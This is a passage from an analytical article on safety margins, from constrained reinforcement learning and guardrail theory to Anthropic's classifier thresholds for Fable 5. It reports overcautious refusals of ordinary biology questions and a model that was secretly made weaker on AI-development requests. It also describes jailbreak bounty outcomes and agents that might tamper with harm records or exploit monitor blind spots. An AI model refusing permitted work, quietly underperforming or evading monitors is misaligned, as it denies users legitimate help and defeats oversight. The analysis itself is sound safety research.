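| Four-legged robot with a limited battery | 69.4% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 203 | 81 |
| Navigation around hazards | 51.2% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 30.8% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0.96 | 0.67 |

CPO removed most of the violations but missed the target on every task. In the first two tasks, none of its 30 runs had an average violation rate of 2% or less. The comparison puts CPO at some disadvantage, since a cost that appears only in the rare episodes over the limit gives it little to learn from. CPO exceeded the target by between one and four percentage points, but its bound on the excess is infinite here because Tangri and Calliess did not discount costs, which makes γ equal to 1 and the bound's denominator zero. Their own theorem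 for Canary contains the same denominator.

Canary's better record comes largely from a wider margin. It requires the mean cost plus seven standard deviations to stay below the limit. Cantelli's inequality guarantees that this margin allows at most 2% violations for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. A normal distribution would need only 2.05 standard deviations.

In the first two tasks, training settled short of this target, with typical margins of 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations. If the costs had followed a normal distribution, violations would have occurred about once in a billion episodes in the first task and a few times in ten million in the second. They actually occurred in 0.2% and 1.1% of episodes. Even with a margin of five standard deviations, the second task's violation rate was only about half the permitted rate. The trade-off was a reward 60% to 67% lower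 than CPO's in these tasks.

### Step limits for language models

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, where each action is the choice of the next token, a word or part of a word. Rewards usually arrive at the end of an answer, and developers do not discount them, so the discount factor γ is 1. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this makes TRPO's bound meaningless, because the bound divides by 1 − γ, which is then zero. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) states the same problem as a theorem, showing that TRPO's original condition permits no update when γ = 1.

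Bounds that use the length of the answer in place of 1/(1 − γ) are finite but can still be useless. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a 4,096-token answer with a divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. The classical bound then allows a prediction error of 1,677, when the maximum reward is 1. The bound grows with the square of the length, so the divergence would have to be below 0.00000006 per token to bring it under 1.

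Some recent methods try to narrow the gap with better theorems. *Trust Region Masking* derives tighter bounds and excludes an entire answer from the update if it breaks the step limit. The usual alternative is clipping, as in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), TRPO's simpler successor. Clipping works token by token and cannot control the largest divergence in an answer. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound based on the average divergence, which is tighter for long answers. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits for early tokens, because a change there affects everything that follows, and also limits the accumulated change.

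Other work still uses the 2015 theorem mainly as motivation. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) cites it to explain why limiting the change in a policy leads to improvement. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does the same, and requires only that the step limit be greater than zero.

### Testing a policy before release

A step limit has to work for every update that training might produce, but a release test only has to be accurate for the one policy the developer wants to deploy. That policy may come from any training method, with any settings, as long as the test is sound.

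*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a release test. The user chooses a minimum return and a failure probability δ. The algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's return and releases the policy only if this bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. In the paper's experiments, the minimum was the estimated return of the existing policy and δ was 5%.

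The test evaluates the new policy without running it, using only recorded runs of the existing policy. It corrects for the difference between the two policies by importance sampling. If the new policy gives a recorded action a probability of 0.6 and the existing one gave it 0.4, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that run by 1.5. Ten such actions in one run multiply its weight by about 58. The weighted returns have the correct expected value, but a few runs with very large weights can dominate the average, so a reliable lower bound may need a lot of data.

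The developer must also keep the test data separate from the data used to choose the policy. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data and released one that passed, the chance of a wrong release could be as high as 2δ. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the runs to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it once.

They compare three ways of computing the lower bound. The first is a concentration inequality, which holds for any distribution of non-negative weighted returns. It caps each weighted return at a number c, which can only lower the average. If m is the average of n capped returns and s is their standard deviation, the bound for δ = 5% is:

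m − 2.72 · s/√n − 8.6 · c/(n − 1)

The unweighted returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and c is at least 1. With 50 test runs, the last term alone subtracts at least 0.18, but with 900 runs it can subtract as little as 0.01.

The second method is Student's t-test, which assumes that the average follows a normal distribution. For large n, its bound is m − 1.65 · s/√n. The third method, the bootstrap, draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded returns and uses the spread of their averages, with a correction for skewed data. Thomas and colleagues call these two methods semi-safe because they rely on a reasonable but usually false assumption.

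In a test on artificial skewed data, each method was allowed to be wrong 5% of the time. The concentration inequality produced no errors in 100,000 trials at any sample size. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout.

The more cautious tests need more data. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill, no change passed the concentration inequality test with 50 recorded runs, but the test produced improvements with 900. Choosing the candidate by cross-validation lowered this to 400. The bootstrap needed as few as 50 runs, and the t-test fell in between. With 5,000 runs, all three led to an optimal policy.

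A factor of eight to eighteen in data is substantial, but it is small compared with the gap for step limits. Thomas and colleagues also considered conservative policy iteration, the older method whose bound TRPO extends. On their gridworld, a small maze of squares, it would have needed more than about 1,400 runs, the full range of their plot, to make its first change.

Measured error rates were far below the permitted 5%. None of the three methods released a bad policy in the gridworld or in a marketing task based on real company data, and all three had error rates below 0.6% on Mountain Car. These results are weaker evidence for the bootstrap than they seem, because the existing policies left much room for improvement. Most candidates were probably better, and even a careless test makes few mistakes when few candidates are bad. A harder trial would use candidates slightly worse than the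 existing policy. The marketing results also come from only ten repetitions.

The guarantee is weaker when developers use the test repeatedly. In the version that Thomas and colleagues recommend, and used for these error rates, developers keep old test data in the pool and use them to help choose later candidates. The proof does not cover this reuse after the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues argue that the resulting bias is small compared with the slack in the concentration inequality. This is plausible, but the argument does not apply to developers who use the bootstrap instead.

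The other detail is a mistake in the original paper, which put the chance of at least one bad release over k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this to kδ. At 5% per release, the bound reaches 100% after 20 releases and no longer guarantees anything. A developer who wants 5% over all 20 has to test each one at 0.25%, which raises the 2.72 in the formula to 3.66 and the 8.6 to 15.6. This stricter test is practical with enough data, but only if the developer plans for it from the start.

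All three methods also assume no distribution shift. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain their advertising policies daily to keep up with such shifts.

### Changing only what the data cover

Another approach builds the caution into the new policy, so that it departs from the old one only where there is enough data. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call their algorithm SPIBB. For every combination of state and action, it counts how often the combination occurs in a fixed dataset. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. Elsewhere it is free to optimise. (The bootstrapping in the name refers to this fallback on the old policy and has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap.)

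The conservatism parameter is N. Their theorem states how much worse than the old policy the new one can be, with probability at least 1 − δ, for a given N. *More for Less* (2023) solves it for the count needed to keep the loss below ζ:

N = 32 · V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2 · S · A · 2ˢ/δ)

V is the largest possible return, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The main test in the SPIBB paper was a gridworld with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1, in which the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. For a permitted loss of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, the formula requires about 33 million visits to each combination of state and action that the new policy may change. Laroche and colleagues also give an older condition, for methods that need enough data on every combination, which has 8 in place of 32 and requires about 8.2 million visits to each.

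The full theorem has a slightly lower requirement because it also counts the improvement that the algorithm estimates from the data. If that estimate is 0.2, the maximum, the requirement falls to about 3.6 million.

The thresholds in the experiments were 5, 10 and 20. At 20, the theorem guarantees only that the new policy's return is at most about 128 lower than the old one's, before counting any expected improvement, although returns on this task cannot fall by more than 1. Laroche and colleagues write that SPIBB works if the threshold N is large enough to ensure safety and small enough to allow improvement, but for this gridworld, no N meets both conditions under the theorem with a dataset of normal size.

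The small thresholds nevertheless worked well. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets per setting and measured the average result for the worst 1% of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on estimates for actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. In the gridworld, SPIBB matched or beat the old policy even in the worst 1%, except with low thresholds on datasets of only ten runs. When a random policy had collected the data, thresholds of 10 or less were not completely safe on datasets of 20 runs or fewer. So most of the protection came from ignoring the rarest combinations of state and action, which requires a threshold of a handful of visits rather than millions.

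SPIBB has to copy the baseline policy's probability for any action that is rarely seen in the data. A variant can instead lower that probability if the action looks bad. This removes the guarantee, but the variant was safer than the original in most of the experiments.

Competing methods also had trouble with their derived margins. Two of them include a safety test that failed in every experiment, so Laroche and colleagues reported the policies without it. An earlier release test by Thomas and colleagues performed best with its parameter δ set to 0.9. If δ is the usual failure probability, this setting allows the test to be wrong up to 90% of the time.

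Later work continued to tune the threshold. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) sets it to 10 because this seemed the best compromise, and *More for Less* calls it a hyperparameter just before deriving the count the theorem requires.

A threshold can be tuned well only if there are enough chances to test it. On a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues found that a threshold of 1 was enough to improve the average result, but the worst 10% of runs improved only at thresholds of about 8 or more. They learned this from 300 training runs, many of which ended badly. Their intended applications include crop management and clinical tests, where the result of one bad policy may take years to appear.

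## Guardrails that bound the probability of harm

When a single bad decision could do too much harm to learn from, a system has to predict harm instead of tallying past cases. One way is to keep many hypotheses about how the world works and, among those that still fit the evidence, judge each action by the one that gives the highest probability of harm. A guardrail classifier usually relies on the score of a single trained model instead.

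### The most alarming plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI agent takes it. The guardrail uses a set of hypotheses, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how likely an action is to cause harm. Each hypothesis starts with a weight equal to its prior, which is its probability before any data arrive. After each observation, the guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior.

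The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior and keeps hypothesis i if:

posterior of i ≥ α × (total posterior of i and all hypotheses ranked above it)

The guardrail then finds the highest probability of harm that any of the kept hypotheses predicts for the action, and blocks the action if this is above a threshold C. The developer sets two conservatism parameters, C and α, where α determines how plausible a hypothesis must be to be kept. Lowering either makes the guardrail stricter.

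Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant proposes to heat a reactor, and the guardrail has three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Share of the total down to its rank | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.80 | 0.80/0.80 = 1 | 0.1% |
| The cooling is weak | 0.15 | 0.15/0.95 = 0.16 | 1% |
| The pressure valve is stuck | 0.05 | 0.05/1.00 = 0.05 | 30% |

Let C be 5%. With α = 0.1, the guardrail drops the stuck-valve hypothesis, and it allows the action because the highest remaining prediction is 1%. With α = 0.01, it keeps that hypothesis and blocks the action on the same evidence. The decision changes at α = 0.05. A guardrail that used the posterior-weighted average of the predictions would get 1.7% and allow the action.

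The theorem requires α to be below δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm predicted by any kept hypothesis is at least the true probability of harm, for every action at every time.

The proof relies on a limit to how far the evidence can count against the true hypothesis. If the data come from the true hypothesis, the quantity 1/posterior for that hypothesis never rises on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Such a gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever multiplying the stake by twenty. Similarly, the probability that the true hypothesis's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. So if α is smaller than δ times the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true hypothesis, and the highest prediction among the hypotheses it keeps is at least as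 high as the true one.

If the three hypotheses began with equal priors and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0167. An α of 0.01 meets this condition, but 0.1 would require a δ above 30%. Bengio and colleagues also construct a case in which the posterior of the true hypothesis falls almost as far as the theorem allows, with probability at least δ, so this step of the proof cannot be tightened in general.

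Two other proven bounds do not use α. The first divides the largest product of a hypothesis's posterior and its predicted harm by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. In the example, this gives 0.015/0.0167, or 90%, compared with 30% from the theorem above. With a δ of 1%, it gives 450%, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The second bound assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution. It uses the predicted harm of the hypothesis with the largest product, here the stuck valve. This value is guaranteed to be high enough to bound the true probability of harm after some finite number of observations, but the theorem does not give that number, so a developer cannot tell when the bound starts to hold.

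### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten actions had ten features, randomly set to 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward, and an action's average reward was the number of those features set to 1. Actual rewards varied around the average with a standard deviation of 1. The guardrail assigned the same prior probability to all 1,024 possible lists.

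If a reward exceeded a limit E, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. E was the average reward of the best action, so that action caused an explosion half the time. The agent favoured actions with high expected rewards, which were also the dangerous ones. It could take at most 25 actions per episode, and the episode ended early if the guardrail rejected all ten available actions.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several values of C. One used the α rule, one used the rule for independent observations (although the observations here were not independent), and one used the posterior average. The fourth was given the true list, which the others did not have. With this guardrail, there were no deaths when C was small enough, but the death rate was moderately high at C = 0.1.

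This result concerns C alone, because the cheating guardrail had nothing left to learn. Average rewards are whole numbers, so the rules of the game determine the most dangerous action that it could allow:

| C | Average reward below E | Chance of explosion per action | Chance over 25 such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 15.9% | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.3% | 44% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.13% | 3.3% |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.003% | 0.08% |

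With each stricter row, the agent's average reward per action falls at least one more unit below that of the best action. The table also shows that C limits the risk of a single action, not a whole episode. Over T actions, the theorem limits the total chance of harm to δ + T × C. A developer who wants at most a 2% chance of harm over 1,000 actions could set δ to 1% and C to 0.001%.

The theorem applies only when α is below δ/1,024, which is about 0.00005 for a δ of 5%. If α is 0.001 or above, no δ below 1 satisfies this condition.

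The covered values of α are very restrictive at the start. All 1,024 lists then have the same posterior, and any covered α keeps all of them, including the list in which every feature pays. The guardrail allows an action only if it would be safe even if that list were the true one. With C = 0.1, the rules of the game imply that no action passes this test in about 51% of episodes. Those episodes end before the first action, with no explosion and no reward.

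A looser value such as α = 0.1 keeps only ten lists at the start, so the true one is missing in about 99% of episodes. Another list that predicts at least as much harm may serve in its place, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) describes the results as consistent with the theory. The results are weak evidence about real tasks, because the true list was always among the 1,024 candidate lists and a computer could calculate the posterior exactly.

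### An agent that assumes the worst

The guardrail needs a definition of harm that every hypothesis can apply. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had earlier described an agent that needs no such definition. Its hypotheses are world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow from any sequence of actions. At each step, the agent takes the models from highest posterior to lowest until their combined posterior exceeds p, the pessimism parameter. (Cohen and Hutter write it as β, which already stands for the confidence multiplier here.) The agent then picks the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models. With the posteriors in the reactor example, p = 0.9 would keep two hypotheses and p = 0.99 would keep all three.

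Since such an agent would seldom try anything new, it can defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. It defers whenever its worst-case reward is zero, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they give no bound on how long either takes.

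Their safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened:

chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − p)/w

Here w is the prior weight of a doomsday model, which matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence gathered before E can count against it. If p is high enough to include this model, any plan that causes E straight away has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

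E can be any event that a computer could recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to describe the event or even think of it in advance. The theorem also applies to useful events that have never happened, so a very pessimistic agent leaves those to its mentor too.

For a failure probability δ, the derived value of p is 1 − δw, where w is the prior weight of a model built from the true world and the unforeseen event. A developer would need to know that world and that event to calculate p, but the method exists because nobody knows them.

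The value would probably be extreme in any case. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit of program length, a standard choice in this kind of theory, and the doomsday model is only 100 bits long. For a δ of 1%, p would have to be within about 8 × 10⁻³³ of 1. A developer who settled for p = 0.99 would have a meaningful bound only if w were above 1%.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the small prior is less of a problem than it looks. The agent could first watch the mentor for a long time and use the resulting posterior as its new prior, which could give the true model a large weight. This solves only part of the problem, because the doomsday model's weight is the true model's weight times a constant that doesn't change however long the agent watches. The two models fit equally well until E happens. If describing E takes 30 extra bits, the constant is about one in a billion. For a δ of 1%,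 p must still be within about one in a hundred billion of 1.

The calculations are also infeasible for a rich set of models. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal that could inspire practical approximations, and their paper contains proofs but no experiments.

### When the true hypothesis is missing

Both theorems assume that the true hypothesis is in the set and has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and only two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings between the two indefinitely, at times coming arbitrarily close to certainty in either one.

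Suppose a fair coin is tossed 100 times, and the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 4, so a typical surplus of ten heads or tails gives odds of about a million to one in favour of one false hypothesis over the other. If only the other hypothesis predicted harm, a guardrail with an α of 0.01 would exclude it.

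Cohen and Hutter reply by making the set so large that the assumption becomes "innocuous". Their example contains every world-model that a computer can simulate in a certain broad sense, including models with randomness. A set this large plausibly contains the truth, but it also widens the derived margin. With n equally likely hypotheses, α must be below δ/n, so a million hypotheses and a δ of 1% require an α below one in a hundred million. In an infinite set, the priors must shrink towards zero, so no fixed α or p works for every hypothesis that might be true.

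Bengio also assumes a sufficiently broad prior and argues that safety could improve with more computing power, because it would bring a trained estimator closer to the true posterior. This would reduce errors in calculating the posterior, but it would not help if the set of hypotheses leaves out the one that predicts the accident.

Bengio and colleagues treat the assumption as an open problem. They suggest that bounds based on partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, might remove the need for one hypothesis that describes the whole world correctly. They also list the opposite danger, a guardrail that greatly overestimates harm, as unsolved.

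The theory also relies on accurate records of harm. One hypothesis may predict actual harm, while another predicts only what someone records as harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. If the agent tampers with the records, the data start to favour the hypothesis that predicts only recorded harm, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering as harm, so that the system can try to avoid the first instance.

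In follow-up work so far, the approach remains a research plan. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites it and asks whether a "Scientist AI" could be a safer path than superintelligent agents.

In a forum post introducing the paper, one of its co-authors agreed with the likely objection that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the posterior and search for the cautious hypothesis, and Bengio and colleagues note that finding the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. An agent trained to get its actions approved might also learn to find cases where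 the network underestimates harm, so the network's errors would not be random.

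## Refusal thresholds in deployed language models

Companies that run language models screen them with guardrail classifiers and set the refusal threshold by experiment. Anthropic has reported that, for its Constitutional Classifiers, it decided how many harmless requests it was willing to block and chose thresholds to match. Those thresholds then determined the miss rate.

### From a score to a refusal

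*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with two classifiers, one that scores the user's request and one that scores the model's answer. Both learn from synthetic examples based on a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. After each token of the answer, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this probability exceeds a threshold.

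A single high-scoring token can trigger a refusal, so longer answers have more chances to trigger one. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-token answer would have about a 1% chance. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are closely correlated, so the real figure is lower. The system's 2026 successor also averages the score over recent tokens so that an isolated spike does not end an answer.

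Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless exchanges are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful exchanges are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A better classifier separates the groups further by raising the harmful mean to 4.

| Classifier | Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
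| Old | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| New | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| New | 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% |

Raising the old classifier's threshold from 1 to 2 cuts false positives by 86% but makes misses seven times as common. The new classifier achieves the same cut with no additional misses. If the developer keeps the threshold at 1 with the new classifier, the whole improvement goes into catching more harm, and users notice no difference. The false positive rate alone can't distinguish the old classifier with a raised threshold from the new classifier with the same cut in false positives.

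A refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges a system blocks. Out of 10 million exchanges, a system with a refusal rate of 0.38% blocks 38,000, and one with a rate of 0.05% blocks 5,000. If 1,000 of the 10 million are harmful, the 5,000 blocked exchanges could include 990 of them or only 10.

Misses are also much harder to count than false positives. A developer can estimate false positives by reviewing the 5,000 blocked exchanges. But if 100 harmful exchanges got through, they are scattered among almost 10 million others, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 to find one. Developers therefore pay people to attack the system and report how long they tried and what they found. These tests show how much effort a bypass takes, but they don't give a miss rate for real traffic.

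### How Anthropic chose its first thresholds

Sharma and colleagues began with a prototype that put robustness first. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to give detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions.

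The prototype refused 44% of its traffic, too much for a commercial chatbot, so this result needed repeating at a usable refusal rate. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74%. It also let through fewer harmful answers than the prototype on a sample of the testers' prompts. Loosening a threshold on the same scores cannot reduce the number of harmful answers let through, so the classifiers themselves must have improved. But the testers had written those prompts against the prototype, and nobody had yet tried to find the new version's own weaknesses.

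For a further version, limited to chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues explain how they set the thresholds. They tried many pairs of values, one for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits on false positives:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more than an unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations;
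- at most 5% on single questions from WildChat;
- at most 5 percentage points more than an unguarded model on OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusals.

Here the developer fixes the acceptable inconvenience and accepts the resulting misses, whereas in safe optimisation the developer fixes the acceptable chance of an accident and accepts however slow the search becomes. Some methods prove an error limit for a threshold, but this search did not.

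The resulting system blocked 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, while the model alone blocked 14%. Sharma and colleagues drew these attempts from the collection they used to choose thresholds. If these particular attempts were also used for that choice, the 95% figure is slightly too high, though choosing two thresholds allows little overfitting to thousands of examples.

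The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The paper reports that this increase was not statistically significant. It was an average over all kinds of traffic, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

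In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded in this way, again on chemical weapons. By its estimate, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for five days, and then one participant found a universal jailbreak and another found one that Anthropic considered borderline. The prototype had survived a similar number of hours, but its test had a different refusal rate and ten questions, while the public test had eight questions and an automatic grader that told participants at once whether an answer counted.

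### A second threshold

The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little computation, and checks only the flagged exchanges with a second classifier that needs more. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. An exchange goes to the second classifier if its probe score exceeds the first threshold. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the second classifier's at 0.45, and compares the result with the refusal threshold.

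A false positive in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't bother the user, so that stage's threshold can be much stricter. When the system ran on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At these rates, more than 99% of the escalated exchanges would still get a normal answer.

The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage escalates, so it cannot block harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 95% of those, the cascade blocks 93.1% of all harmful exchanges. A perfect second stage would raise this to only 98%.

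In an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal testing. They could focus on limiting misses in that stage because its false positives never reach the user. The second stage controls what the user sees, so they limited false positives there by choosing a threshold at which the classifier on its own would flag 0.1% of WildChat.

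The comparison covered four systems. A technique counted as a serious bypass if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Compute for safeguards, relative to the first row | Refusals on real traffic | Serious bypasses | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
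| One classifier that sees both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest result in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is that added compute fell from 23.7% to about 1%. Its summary also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from a different system with a different constitution and threshold rule. Cunningham and colleagues also ran the older design themselves (first row of the table), and the refusal rate fell by about a third from that baseline. The final system refuses slightly more often than the two before it.

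There is less evidence on misses. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious bypass and no universal jailbreak. Its rate of 0.005 bypasses per thousand queries was the lowest of the four systems. But with only one discovery, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the measured rates of the other three. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade in the third row.

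OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is related to biology. Topic is easier to judge than intent, but a topic filter also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage. Anyone can download an open guard model, and whoever runs it sets the threshold, so its publisher has no single value in use to report.

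### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier was triggered, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

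This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each session had 20 exchanges, and each exchange had an independent 0.25% chance of a fallback, about 5% of sessions would include one. The figure is also an average over users whose rates differ widely. A biologist would see fallbacks often, while someone who never mentions biology or security might never see one.

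Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its classifiers had previously blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and the company was no longer certain that this was enough. A classifier set this broadly works much like a topic filter, because it hardly distinguishes harmful queries from harmless ones.

The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* shows the effect on ordinary exam questions. It tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark, 15 from each of eight subjects.

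| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The overall block rate of 36% depends on how many biology questions the tester chose to include, so it means little. The test is too small to show that the classifier was stricter with high-school biology than with virology, because a gap of four questions could be due to chance. The results support Anthropic's description of the launch setting and show that the setting covered natural selection in giraffes.

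Silicon Canals describes tests in which the question "What are mitochondria" went to Opus 4.8, and cites a disease-modelling researcher who triggered the classifier in sessions containing only the word "Hello". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted routine work such as incident response and basic forensics. These individual cases don't show how often this happens, but no theory of biological risk would justify flagging a greeting.

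Fable 5 answered requests about developing frontier language models, but Anthropic had deliberately made it less effective on them and at first did not tell the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the company's reasoning that recent models can speed up their own development and that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports critics' view that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't.

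Hiding a restriction also prevents anyone but the developer from measuring its errors. A user who gets a weak answer to a harmless question can't tell whether the safeguard caused it, so users don't report these false positives.

Anthropic soon made the restriction visible. A June 11 changelog entry in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 calls the original design the "initial version". *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* lists AI model engineering among the subjects on which the system refused flagged prompts or had a weaker model answer them. But in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log, not in the answer, so people who tested Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured.

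### What Anthropic calls a safety margin

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it could not check their nationality in real time, and restored access on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of these events and explains how it uses the term "safety margin".

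Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier". For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A further post in July sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

1. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware.
2. High-risk dual uses, which are legitimate only in the right hands, such as penetration testing.
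3. Low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find.
4. Benign uses, such as debugging.

The classifiers are meant to block the first two categories. The safety margin consists of a large fraction of the third category and, unintentionally, some of the fourth. Anthropic writes, "We can adjust the size of the safety margin".

The term means the same here as it does for robots and optimisers, but neither post quantifies the margin. They give no threshold, no share of harmless requests that fall inside the margin, and no estimate of how many harmful requests it catches. Users can infer from "much larger" that more requests will be blocked, but not how many additional harmful requests the larger margin will catch.

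Anthropic's main argument for the width is about costs. A wrongly blocked question is a nuisance, while the misuse of a model that can help with biological weapons could be catastrophic. If a classifier's score were an accurate probability of harm p, a developer should block whenever:

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false positive)

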